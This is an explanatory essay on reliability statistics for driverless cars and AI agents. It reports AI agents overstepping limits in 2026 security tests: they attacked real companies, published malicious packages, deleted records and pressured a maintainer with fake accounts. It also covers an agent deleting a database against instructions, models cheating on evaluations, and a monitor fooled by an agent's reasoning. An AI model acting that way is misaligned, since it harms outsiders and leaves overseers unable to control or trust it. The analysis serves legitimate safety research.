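Clusters like these make the usual confidence intervals too narrow. If the 13 entries were independent, the 95% interval for the long-run average over the same amount of driving would run from 6.9 to 22.2, with an upper end 1.7 times the observed number. But the record is closer to three independent events, each a day when a badly handled closure lay on the cars' route. For three events, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and the upper end is nearly three times the observed number. Even that interval does not allow for uncertainty about how many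 cars each closure will affect.

Statisticians can correct for clustering with a dispersion factor, the ratio of the actual variance in the counts to the variance that independent events would have. They then multiply the standard error by the square root of this factor. If clusters arrive independently, the factor equals the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of events. For the construction zones it is

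(1² + 5² + 7²) / (1 + 5 + 7) = 75/13 ≈ 5.8,

so the standard error is about 2.4 times as large as the simple calculation suggests.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, applied this correction to Californian test records from December 2017 to November 2019. They counted disengagements (occasions when a test car left autonomous mode) rather than crashes. Waymo's dispersion factor was 2.03 and Pony AI's was 2.99. Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to be falling by about 2% a month. This weak trend was close to significant with the ordinary standard error, but with the corrected one it could not be distinguished from no change.

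Waymo's intervals for crashes treat them as independent. This assumption is probably close to the truth for the crashes so far, which mostly involved different road users at different times and places. It may be badly wrong for a rare condition that affects a whole city at once, such as a flash flood or a power cut. The fleet's advantage amounts to 55 serious crashes over its entire history. A shared flaw that caused 55 such crashes in a single day, involving about 1% of today's fleet, would cancel that advantage. Nothing like this has happened, but a Poisson interval calculated from ordinary days does not account for the possibility.

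### What an update does to the record

The 271.3 million miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part for a useful comparison. It points out that researchers also pool data from several manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far. To judge whether the next release is safe, Waymo instead uses a safety case, a structured argument with test results that it prepares before release.

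On the second question, Pan and colleagues take the strict view that engineers should retest the affected parts after any change. The school-bus flaw shows that these parts can be hard to identify.

A single release provides less evidence about more severe outcomes, because they are rarer. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. At three million miles a week, a release that stays in service for two months covers about 26 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 98 injury crashes, five or six serious-injury crashes and 0.3 deaths. Before it is replaced, a release can therefore provide good evidence about injuries, modest evidence about serious injuries and almost none about deaths. An agent that changes itself as it works would have an even shorter record for each version.

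### Counting old evidence without trusting it fully

An assessor could carry the whole record over to a new version, assuming that the update made nothing worse, or discard it and ignore 271 million miles of relevant experience. Conservative Bayesian inference offers a compromise. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) both apply it to driverless cars.

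Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior distribution, which states how plausible the assessor finds every possible crash rate before the test. Few assessors can provide one honestly, and a prior chosen for convenience may be more optimistic than anyone intended. The conservative method requires much less, such as confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some low value ε. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

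Suppose the assessor wants to know whether the rate is below a limit p, and the cars have driven n miles without a crash of the relevant kind. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise it is just above p, because a car only slightly over the limit is the hardest bad car to detect. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence that the rate is below p = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

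For example, suppose an assessor starts out 90% sure that the cars' death rate is at least a hundred times lower than the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% confident that the cars' rate is no higher than the human one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* compares this with RAND's figure of 275 million miles. The difference comes entirely from the initial belief, so the assessor needs good reasons for it.

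The method requires many more test miles once people have died. With the 43 deaths from RAND's second calculation, it needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. The test had been short because of a belief that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver. A car that safe would almost never be involved in so many deaths, so they are strong evidence against that belief.

An assessor can use the same formula after an update. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure, from the fleet's record, that the outgoing version's rate is at most 0.05 per million miles, and 90% sure, from the developer's tests and the history of earlier updates, that the new version is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 1% + 10% = 11%. So, before the new version has driven a mile, the assessor can be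 at least 89% sure that its rate is also at most 0.05.

To become 95% sure that the new version is better than human drivers, they need

n = ln((0.95 / 0.05) × (0.11 / 0.89)) / (0.21 − 0.05) ≈ 5.3 million miles

without a serious-injury crash. At three million miles a week, that takes less than two weeks. If the new version is as good as the fleet's record suggests, it has about a 94% chance of driving that far without such a crash. The 3/p rule, which ignores the old record, would require about 14 million miles.

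The result depends heavily on the 90%. If the assessor were only 50% sure that the update had made nothing worse, the distance would rise to about 19 million miles. That is more than the 3/p rule requires, because the rule's 95% is not the probability that the car is safe. A developer could support a figure like 90% by recording whether each type of crash became more or less common after each past release. The figure would apply only to the outcomes recorded. The August 2025 release made the cars worse around school buses, but no collisions resulted, so a record of serious injuries would have shown it as no worse than the previous release.

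## General-purpose AI agents: conduct in situations nobody tested

A driverless taxi does one job on the roads of a few cities, while an agent built on a language model does whatever its user asks, with tools such as a web browser, a database or a terminal for running commands. Its developers release it without knowing which tasks users will give it, which tools customers will connect to it or what it will read while it works.

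### Users write part of the specification

Engineers can usually agree on the right answer for a "No Entry" sign by looking at the image, but the right action for an agent depends on what the user meant, and users seldom say everything they mean. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space doesn't list the files it must keep. Explicit prohibitions help, but agents sometimes break them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

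A correct result doesn't show that the agent worked properly. Pan and colleagues want engineers to count unacceptable methods, such as privacy breaches and unauthorised actions, as failures too. By that definition, an agent fails if it books the right flight with somebody else's credit card, but succeeds if it stops and asks for help because it lacks necessary information.

The operating domain is just as hard to define. An agent that uses one of 20 tools at each of 30 steps could follow 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, different sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Most of these sequences make no sense, but nobody can list the sensible ones, so in practice the agent's domain is whatever its permissions allow.

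An agent's conduct can also change even if its model stays frozen, because its tools, its memory and the web pages it reads can change. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the model presents as current. A technician follows it and the repair is wrong, although no single component seems to have failed.

### Whether an agent does the same thing twice

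Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how consistently agents perform. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service work, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

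Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, made some tools fail, and altered the format of the data that tools returned.

They calculate the consistency of results as

C = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

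Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so it scores 0.64, and its chance of getting any given task right five times in a row is 59%. The second always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. Only the second agent's users can learn which tasks to keep away from it. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the formula measures how repeatable an agent's results are, regardless of how often it succeeds.

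Robustness is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its accuracy under normal conditions. If an agent completes 80% of tasks as originally worded and 60% after rewording, its robustness to wording is 0.75.

Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable by these measures. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools and altered formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more from run to run. Recent models reported confidence that better matched their average success rate, but on GAIA they were no better than earlier models at identifying which of their own answers were wrong.

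The tests cover two sets of tasks and one software setup for each, so other setups might give different results. The gap also can't last indefinitely, because an agent that succeeds on every attempt is perfectly consistent. But an agent that succeeds 99% of the time and does 100 tasks a day still fails about once a day, and the user may not know on which task.

Consistency also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. To measure that, the researchers multiply the share of tasks on which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, which runs from 0.25 for a minor one to 1 for a grave one. One grave violation in 100 tasks therefore counts the same as four minor ones. The researchers leave this result out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. The severity scale can hide one too, because it stops at 1, and a judge might give that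 score to both a large wrong refund and the loss of a company's entire database.

### Security tests that reached real companies

The customers in τ-bench are simulated, but in 2026 several agents acted against real people and companies during tests of how well they could break into computers. In a typical test, testers hide secret text on a practice machine and ask the agent to retrieve it. They switch off the safeguards that would normally block such work to measure the model's full ability.

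In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models, all in exercises built by the same outside company. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

A fifth incident happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls it serious, though it did no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to stay offline, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

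| Model | Tester | Internet access | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | By mistake | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | By mistake | In four runs, attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
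| Internal research model | Anthropic | By mistake | Entered unrelated outside accounts, then stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | By mistake | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Mythos 5 | AISI | On purpose | Submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it |

UK AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in ten of the runs. Two of the actions came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they are far from independent failures, as with Waymo's cars arriving one after another at the same closed lane.

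### Replaying the runs

A model's developer can restart it from any point in a recorded run, whereas air crash investigators can't fly the same airplane again. Anthropic's researchers truncated the Mythos 5 record at chosen actions, sometimes edited what the model had just read, and let the model continue from there many times.

In its written reasoning during the original run, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation, and it clearly treated about 1% of the pieces of evidence as signs of a real system. When the researchers showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, the copies classed 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system.

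Stronger evidence that the system was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. At a point just before it committed to publishing the package, such evidence raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. One unmistakable line stating that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, though in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

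The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in bounds. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when there was one further step between the reminder and the harmful action, and in 40% when there were three. Without a reminder it never stopped. The other two incidents that Anthropic examined in depth showed the same pattern. A rule given at the start of a task may therefore have little effect hundreds of steps later.

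Summaries in the agent's memory mattered too. On long runs, software replaces the older part of the record with a summary to save space. Just before publishing the package, the model admitted in almost none of its answers to test questions that its actions might affect real systems. After a later summary, the same model admitted this in about 40% of its answers, though only its record of the past had changed.

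AISI began its replays from a standard summary of what Mythos 5 had done so far, then either let the model continue or asked it whether an attack would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that some versions stated that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

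Anthropic ran its own replays of the AISI incident. In replays that started from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

A plain statement that the target was real stopped the attack in one set of replays but made no difference in the other, and the reason is unclear. The scenarios differed, as did the wording and position of the statement. An engineer cannot safely assume that telling an agent the truth about its surroundings will restrain it in a third scenario.

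### What the testers concluded

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought these were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated reasoning. It now attributes the conduct to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which they explain away evidence against continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to pursue the task even when this could do harm.

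Anthropic considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of fault, because milder forms had appeared in earlier models. In its four cases, it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the agents to hide their actions. It also considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. The attacks may be unlikely there, but a fading reminder could matter in any long task.

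Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat harmful conduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes its target as simulated. Otherwise, testers could dismiss a fault because of the agent's own reasoning. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor wrongly accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated and raised no alarm. A monitor that depends on the agent's account of events can share the agent's error, just as two protection channels can share a fault when they run the same program.

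### Flaw, misconfiguration or both

Each of Anthropic's four incidents required an open connection and an agent that would use it to attack outsiders. In a fault tree, these two conditions would sit under an AND gate with a third, that testers had switched off safeguards. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. It also found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth.

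The misconfiguration that opened the connection was therefore a necessary cause. It also made the statement about internet access false, which gave the model a reason to treat the real systems it found as simulated. An analyst who multiplied the probability of an open connection by the probability of an attack in ordinary conditions would underestimate the risk, because the same mistake made both more likely.

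AISI's incident helps to separate the two causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that internet access was deliberate in that test, so Mythos 5's fault in attacking an outsider doesn't depend on an accidental connection. According to The Record, AISI accepts that its design and configuration of the test enabled the incident "to some degree". The agent had internet access but no stated limits, so its specification was incomplete.

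The Opus 4.7 case looks most like a missing requirement. The model's reasoning correctly identified the target as a real company but treated the matching name as permission to attack. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked much less often. A sentence listing the permitted targets might have prevented the incident, although a competent human tester would have asked before deleting a stranger's records.

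In most of Anthropic's replays, the internal research model continued the attack. The training flaw is easy to miss because the model originally stopped as soon as its reasoning concluded that the systems were real, which looks like a safeguard working. As the consistency measurements also suggest, a single good outcome is weak evidence about what an agent will do next time.

### Too few kinds of test

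Flight software is hard to test because its permitted failure rate is so low, but the failure here was common enough that a few trials would probably have revealed it. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, a set of five trials would miss the problem only about once in 3,000 sets. Even at the 30% rate of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, ten trials would have a 97% chance of revealing it.

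Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal the behaviour because the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. Similarly, a single ground test with the new rocket's trajectory would have exposed the Ariane 5 flaw, but nobody ran one. Ariane's engineers, however, knew the trajectory and could have put it in the specification, while Anthropic's testers would have had to imagine the situation first.

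The trial also has to last long enough for any harm to occur. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within about 70 actions but didn't publish the package until about the 1,400th. A test that ended after 1,000 actions would have recorded preparations and no harm.

Anthropic has since added this kind of exercise to its tests, but even a perfect score would rule out the flaw only in situations like those tested. OpenAI makes the same point about its own tests in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

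The results of simulated tests are also hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after their reasoning had correctly described the environment as simulated. They might stop if the target were real, or their reasoning might describe a real target as simulated, as Mythos 5's did. Simulated tests don't show which would happen, and testers can't responsibly find out by letting the agent attack a real target.

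### Whether reliability methods carry over

Khlaaf argues that tools built for random hardware failures do not suit AI, whose failures are systematic. Much of the evidence from the incidents supports this. No part had worn out, and replacing the computers would not have changed the behaviour. When researchers recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 repeated the conduct in about 45% of replays from one point and about 80% of runs in a simulated copy of the exercise. According to The Indian Express, AISI also found that in its faulty justifications, the model always described its targets as simulated. If the errors had been random, it would sometimes have wrongly described targets as real.

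A failure rate like those engineers use for pumps would have concealed all this. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents covering six runs, or about one in 23,500. It later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found the same incidents plus the fourth, for a total of seven runs, or about one in 70 million. The second rate is so low because the triggering conditions seldom arose. In a copy of those conditions, the rate was about four in five.

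But systematic failures don't always recur. Agents in the Princeton tests both succeeded and failed at the same task under the same conditions, and even Mythos 5 held back in some replays. Researchers need probabilities to describe such conduct, and they learned most of what they know about the incidents by counting outcomes over repeated trials. Khlaaf's objection is strongest against a single rate averaged over unknown conditions and weaker against a rate measured under stated conditions.

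Pan and colleagues take that second route. They hold that established reliability methods still apply to AI if engineers redefine the main terms:

| Term | For a machine part | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The part stops working as intended | A wrong result, or an unsafe or unauthorised way of reaching it |
| Exposure | Hours of operation | Hours spent on tasks, or the number of times the agent uses a tool |
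| Repair | Replacing or mending the part | Retraining the model, changing its rules or narrowing its permissions |

They would also let evidence lapse when someone changes the model, its instructions, a tool or a source of documents.

Their wider definition of failure covers every one of the incidents, whether or not the agent found the secret text. A test that scored only whether the agent found the text would have counted a successful attack on an outside company as a success.

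Exposure is harder to measure. Hours and tool calls are better than nothing, but neither would have distinguished the dangerous runs from the hundreds of millions of harmless records. The useful measure would have been the number of runs in which an agent had an open connection, no stated limits and no way to finish its task inside the exercise. Nobody knew to count such runs until after the incidents. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that no public collection of field records links agents' failures to their exposure, versions, tools and memory, so engineers can't yet estimate failure rates in real use.

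The rule about lapsed evidence holds up better. Anthropic's newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of simulated exercises, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In contrast, UK AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. An assessor who carried over the old figures would have been too pessimistic about Anthropic's new models and too optimistic about OpenAI's. The fall from 80% to 30% also falls short of the permanent repair that IEC 61508 assumes.

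Both positions require engineers to state the operating domain before they claim any level of safety. The incidents expose a weakness in relying on that statement. The stated domain in Anthropic's exercises was an isolated network, but a mistake in the setup let the agents leave it. A pump might leave its domain because the room gets hotter, whereas an agent can take itself out by using a connection nobody knew was open. Pan and colleagues therefore want controls outside the agent to check each proposed action against a list of permitted tools and targets. They advise engineers to restrict an agent's authority as if the agent were "an untrusted service account".

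### Agents that change themselves

Some agents may also alter their own instructions, tools or even their model's parameters as they learn from their work. Pan and colleagues would treat each change that such an agent keeps as a repair that creates a new version. Engineers would test the new version independently, compare failures before and after the change, and require a person to approve any change with serious consequences.

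Testing each version could take longer than the version lasts. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks a day and keeps one change every night. By the 3/p rule, a day without failures shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3%. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the agent would have to run for 30 days without a failure or a change.

An assessor could still use the record from before the changes by judging how likely each change is to have made the system worse, but these doubts add up. If the assessor is 99% sure that each nightly change did no harm, the chance that at least one of 30 changes did harm could be as high as 30%. And 99% confidence would be hard to justify for a change that no engineer has read.

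The agent's own test scores are a poor basis for that confidence. If a system keeps whichever changes raise its score, it may keep one that exploits a weakness in the test. This is a realistic worry because UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber abilities. A change can also improve one skill while damaging another that the test doesn't measure.

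It is unclear how much an agent has to change before it counts as a new version. If every note in memory counted, an agent that takes notes would never have a valid record, but counting only changes to the model would miss effects like those of the summaries in the Mythos 5 replays. A workable rule would have to depend on whether a change could affect the conduct in question, and nobody can reliably tell that for a language model by reading the change.

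Controls outside the agent partly avoid this problem. If a simple program blocks every connection except those on a short list, engineers can test the program once, and the result stays valid when the agent's memory changes. They can also check before each run that a supposedly isolated machine can't reach the internet, which would have caught the mistake in Anthropic's exercises. But the agent determines what the program has to withstand. A barrier with a rare flaw might hold for years against an agent that seldom tests it, then fail in a day against a new version that tries thousands of ways around it. A barrier's past success is therefore weaker evidence that it will hold than a proof or an exhaustive test showing that there is no way through.

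## Risk budgets proposed for advanced AI

Several researchers have proposed giving advanced AI systems a risk budget like an airliner's, which would require developers to keep the probability of catastrophe within a set limit. An airliner's limit applies to a specific failure condition during one hour of flight. For AI, somebody would first have to decide what counts as a catastrophe, what period the limit covers, and whose systems it applies to.

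Definitions of catastrophe differ widely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses as examples of catastrophic harm. A limit of one in a million would be much harder to meet under OpenAI's definition, which also covers smaller disasters.

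Somebody also has to divide the budget among developers and their models. Suppose a government accepts a chance of one in 10,000 per year that AI kills a million people. If five developers each have four models in use, an equal share for each model is one in 200,000 per year. If a sixth developer ignores the limit and runs a risk of one in 100 per year, the total is about a hundred times what the government accepted, even if the other five stay within their shares.

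### From a risk limit to a capability limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits on risk with other kinds of limit that governments and companies already use for AI. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. People care about the risk itself, but it is very hard to estimate.

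Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first set a risk threshold and use it to choose capability thresholds, which then guide most decisions. To derive capability thresholds from a risk threshold, analysts need a risk model that describes the steps leading from a capability to harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company decides its model may add at most 10⁻⁴ to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts estimate a 2% yearly chance that a capable group attempts an attack, and a 1% chance that the attempt would succeed without the model. If the model raised the chance of success to 3%, it would add 0.02 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 4 × 10⁻⁴, four times the limit. To stay within the limit, the model can raise the chance of success by at most half a percentage point. The company then looks for the test score at which a model starts to give that much help,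 and makes this score its capability threshold.

The probabilities can come from historical data, models or experts. For attacks that have never happened, they come mostly from experts.

This calculation has no separate term for undiscovered flaws. If the tests miss something the model can do, the analysts underestimate its effect on the attack's chance of success. If nobody has thought of a way the model could cause harm, the estimate leaves it out. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive risk models are extremely difficult to build, and suggest starting with a few key scenarios. Until the estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

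### Where the newer methods get their probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the methods used for nuclear plants and spacecraft. The paper explains that analysts can't simply combine the failure rates of an AI system's parts, because a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and the system may fail in ways that nobody has included in the diagram of possible failures.

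Their assessors look for hazards by systematically examining a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting and the areas of society it could affect. They trace each hazard forward from the system to the harm, and backward from the harm to whatever in the system would make it possible. For each path, they estimate likelihood and severity from test results, theory and comparisons with reference examples, and they record their assumptions.

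Because historical data are scarce, the assessors choose a probability band, typically one order of magnitude wide, instead of an exact figure. Bands represent this uncertainty better than exact figures, but they widen quickly when analysts multiply them. If a path has three steps, each with a conditional probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of the whole path is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

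Wisakanto and colleagues call for an ample buffer in the assessed risk to cover completely unforeseen failures. Their method therefore makes some allowance for undiscovered flaws, but the assessor has to judge how large the buffer should be, and evidence from known hazards is little help in setting it.

Another approach produces estimates in deaths or dollars. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray and colleagues, multiplies how often somebody attempts an attack, how likely the attempt is to succeed and how much harm a success does. Analysts first use historical data to estimate these quantities for attacks made without AI. Experts then judge how much each would change if criminals had a model with a given score on a standard test. Analysts turn the experts' answers into probability distributions and draw thousands of random values from them to get a range for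 yearly damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks and also uses language models in place of some of the experts. Modest increases in each quantity can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to eight, the success rate to 3% and the cost per success to $1.2 million, the expected damage rises to about $35 million a year.

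In this model, a criminal uses AI as a tool. A flaw that made an AI system attack somebody on its own initiative, as in the 2026 incidents, would need a separate scenario. A hidden ability could also distort the estimate, because the experts base their judgements on test scores, which are too low if the system performed below its real ability.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a Bayesian network that estimates the probability of crossing a stated risk threshold. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives. But it can't directly represent feedback, such as defenders improving because attackers have improved. It also needs many probabilities. For an event with ten yes-or-no causes, a full table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, most of which experts would have to supply. A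 flaw can have its own place in the network only if somebody has thought of that kind of flaw.

Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. With ten inputs, there are 45 pairs that might be correlated. One hidden ability could make an AI model better at several steps of an attack at once. Multiplying the separate averages for those steps would then understate the risk, much as it does for two protection channels that share a program.

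### What the leading developers commit to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), all three are based on capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and release controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments", in which the developer takes certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. The thresholds are defined by what a model can do rather than by a maximum probability of catastrophe.

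In its framework, OpenAI (2026) puts a number on severity and says it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. To allow for undiscovered abilities, it treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum, and it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It also says that this framework describes how it meets its legal duties, and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

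Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter in form. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

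The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each capability threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard regardless of what its competitors do, but it promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead. Anthropic also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

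The main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) follow the same logic as the two-part sum for software that may contain a flaw. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic judges severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive to be "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It also judges that if such a flaw exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

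Someone has to assign numbers to the words before the two can be multiplied. If "very unlikely" means 1% and the safeguards fail 40% of the time, the risk is 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 0.01% and the safeguards fail 20% of the time, the risk is 0.002%, which is 200 times smaller.

In its report, Anthropic separately assesses flaws that appear only in some situations and rates their expected harm as low, but lists as a limitation that they may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. In the same report, it raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

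Outside reviewers have disputed some of the reasoning. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concludes that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but asked only for minor changes. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi sums up METR's position: it questions the method but agrees that the risk is low.

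Some people want outsiders to be able to check or enforce these limits. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, and proposes translating them into numerical minimum standards with specified evidence. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models with unacceptable risks. A regulator with that power would need some definition of "unacceptable", and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set one because the public bears the risk.

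### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A developer might calculate a very small probability of catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that nobody should take such a figure at face value. It is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound, and the chance that the argument is unsound may be much larger than the figure.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

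P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

This is the two-part sum again, with a flawed argument in place of flawed software. Say the developer claims a risk of 10⁻⁶, there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 10⁻³ if it is. The total is

10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

eleven times the claimed figure. About 91% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

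The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

| Calculated risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 10⁻¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

Cutting the calculated risk a thousandfold barely changes the total risk, but checking the argument more thoroughly, enough to lower the chance of a flaw to 0.1%, cuts the total by more than 80%.

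A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. A statistical study cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying errors that wouldn't necessarily change a conclusion.

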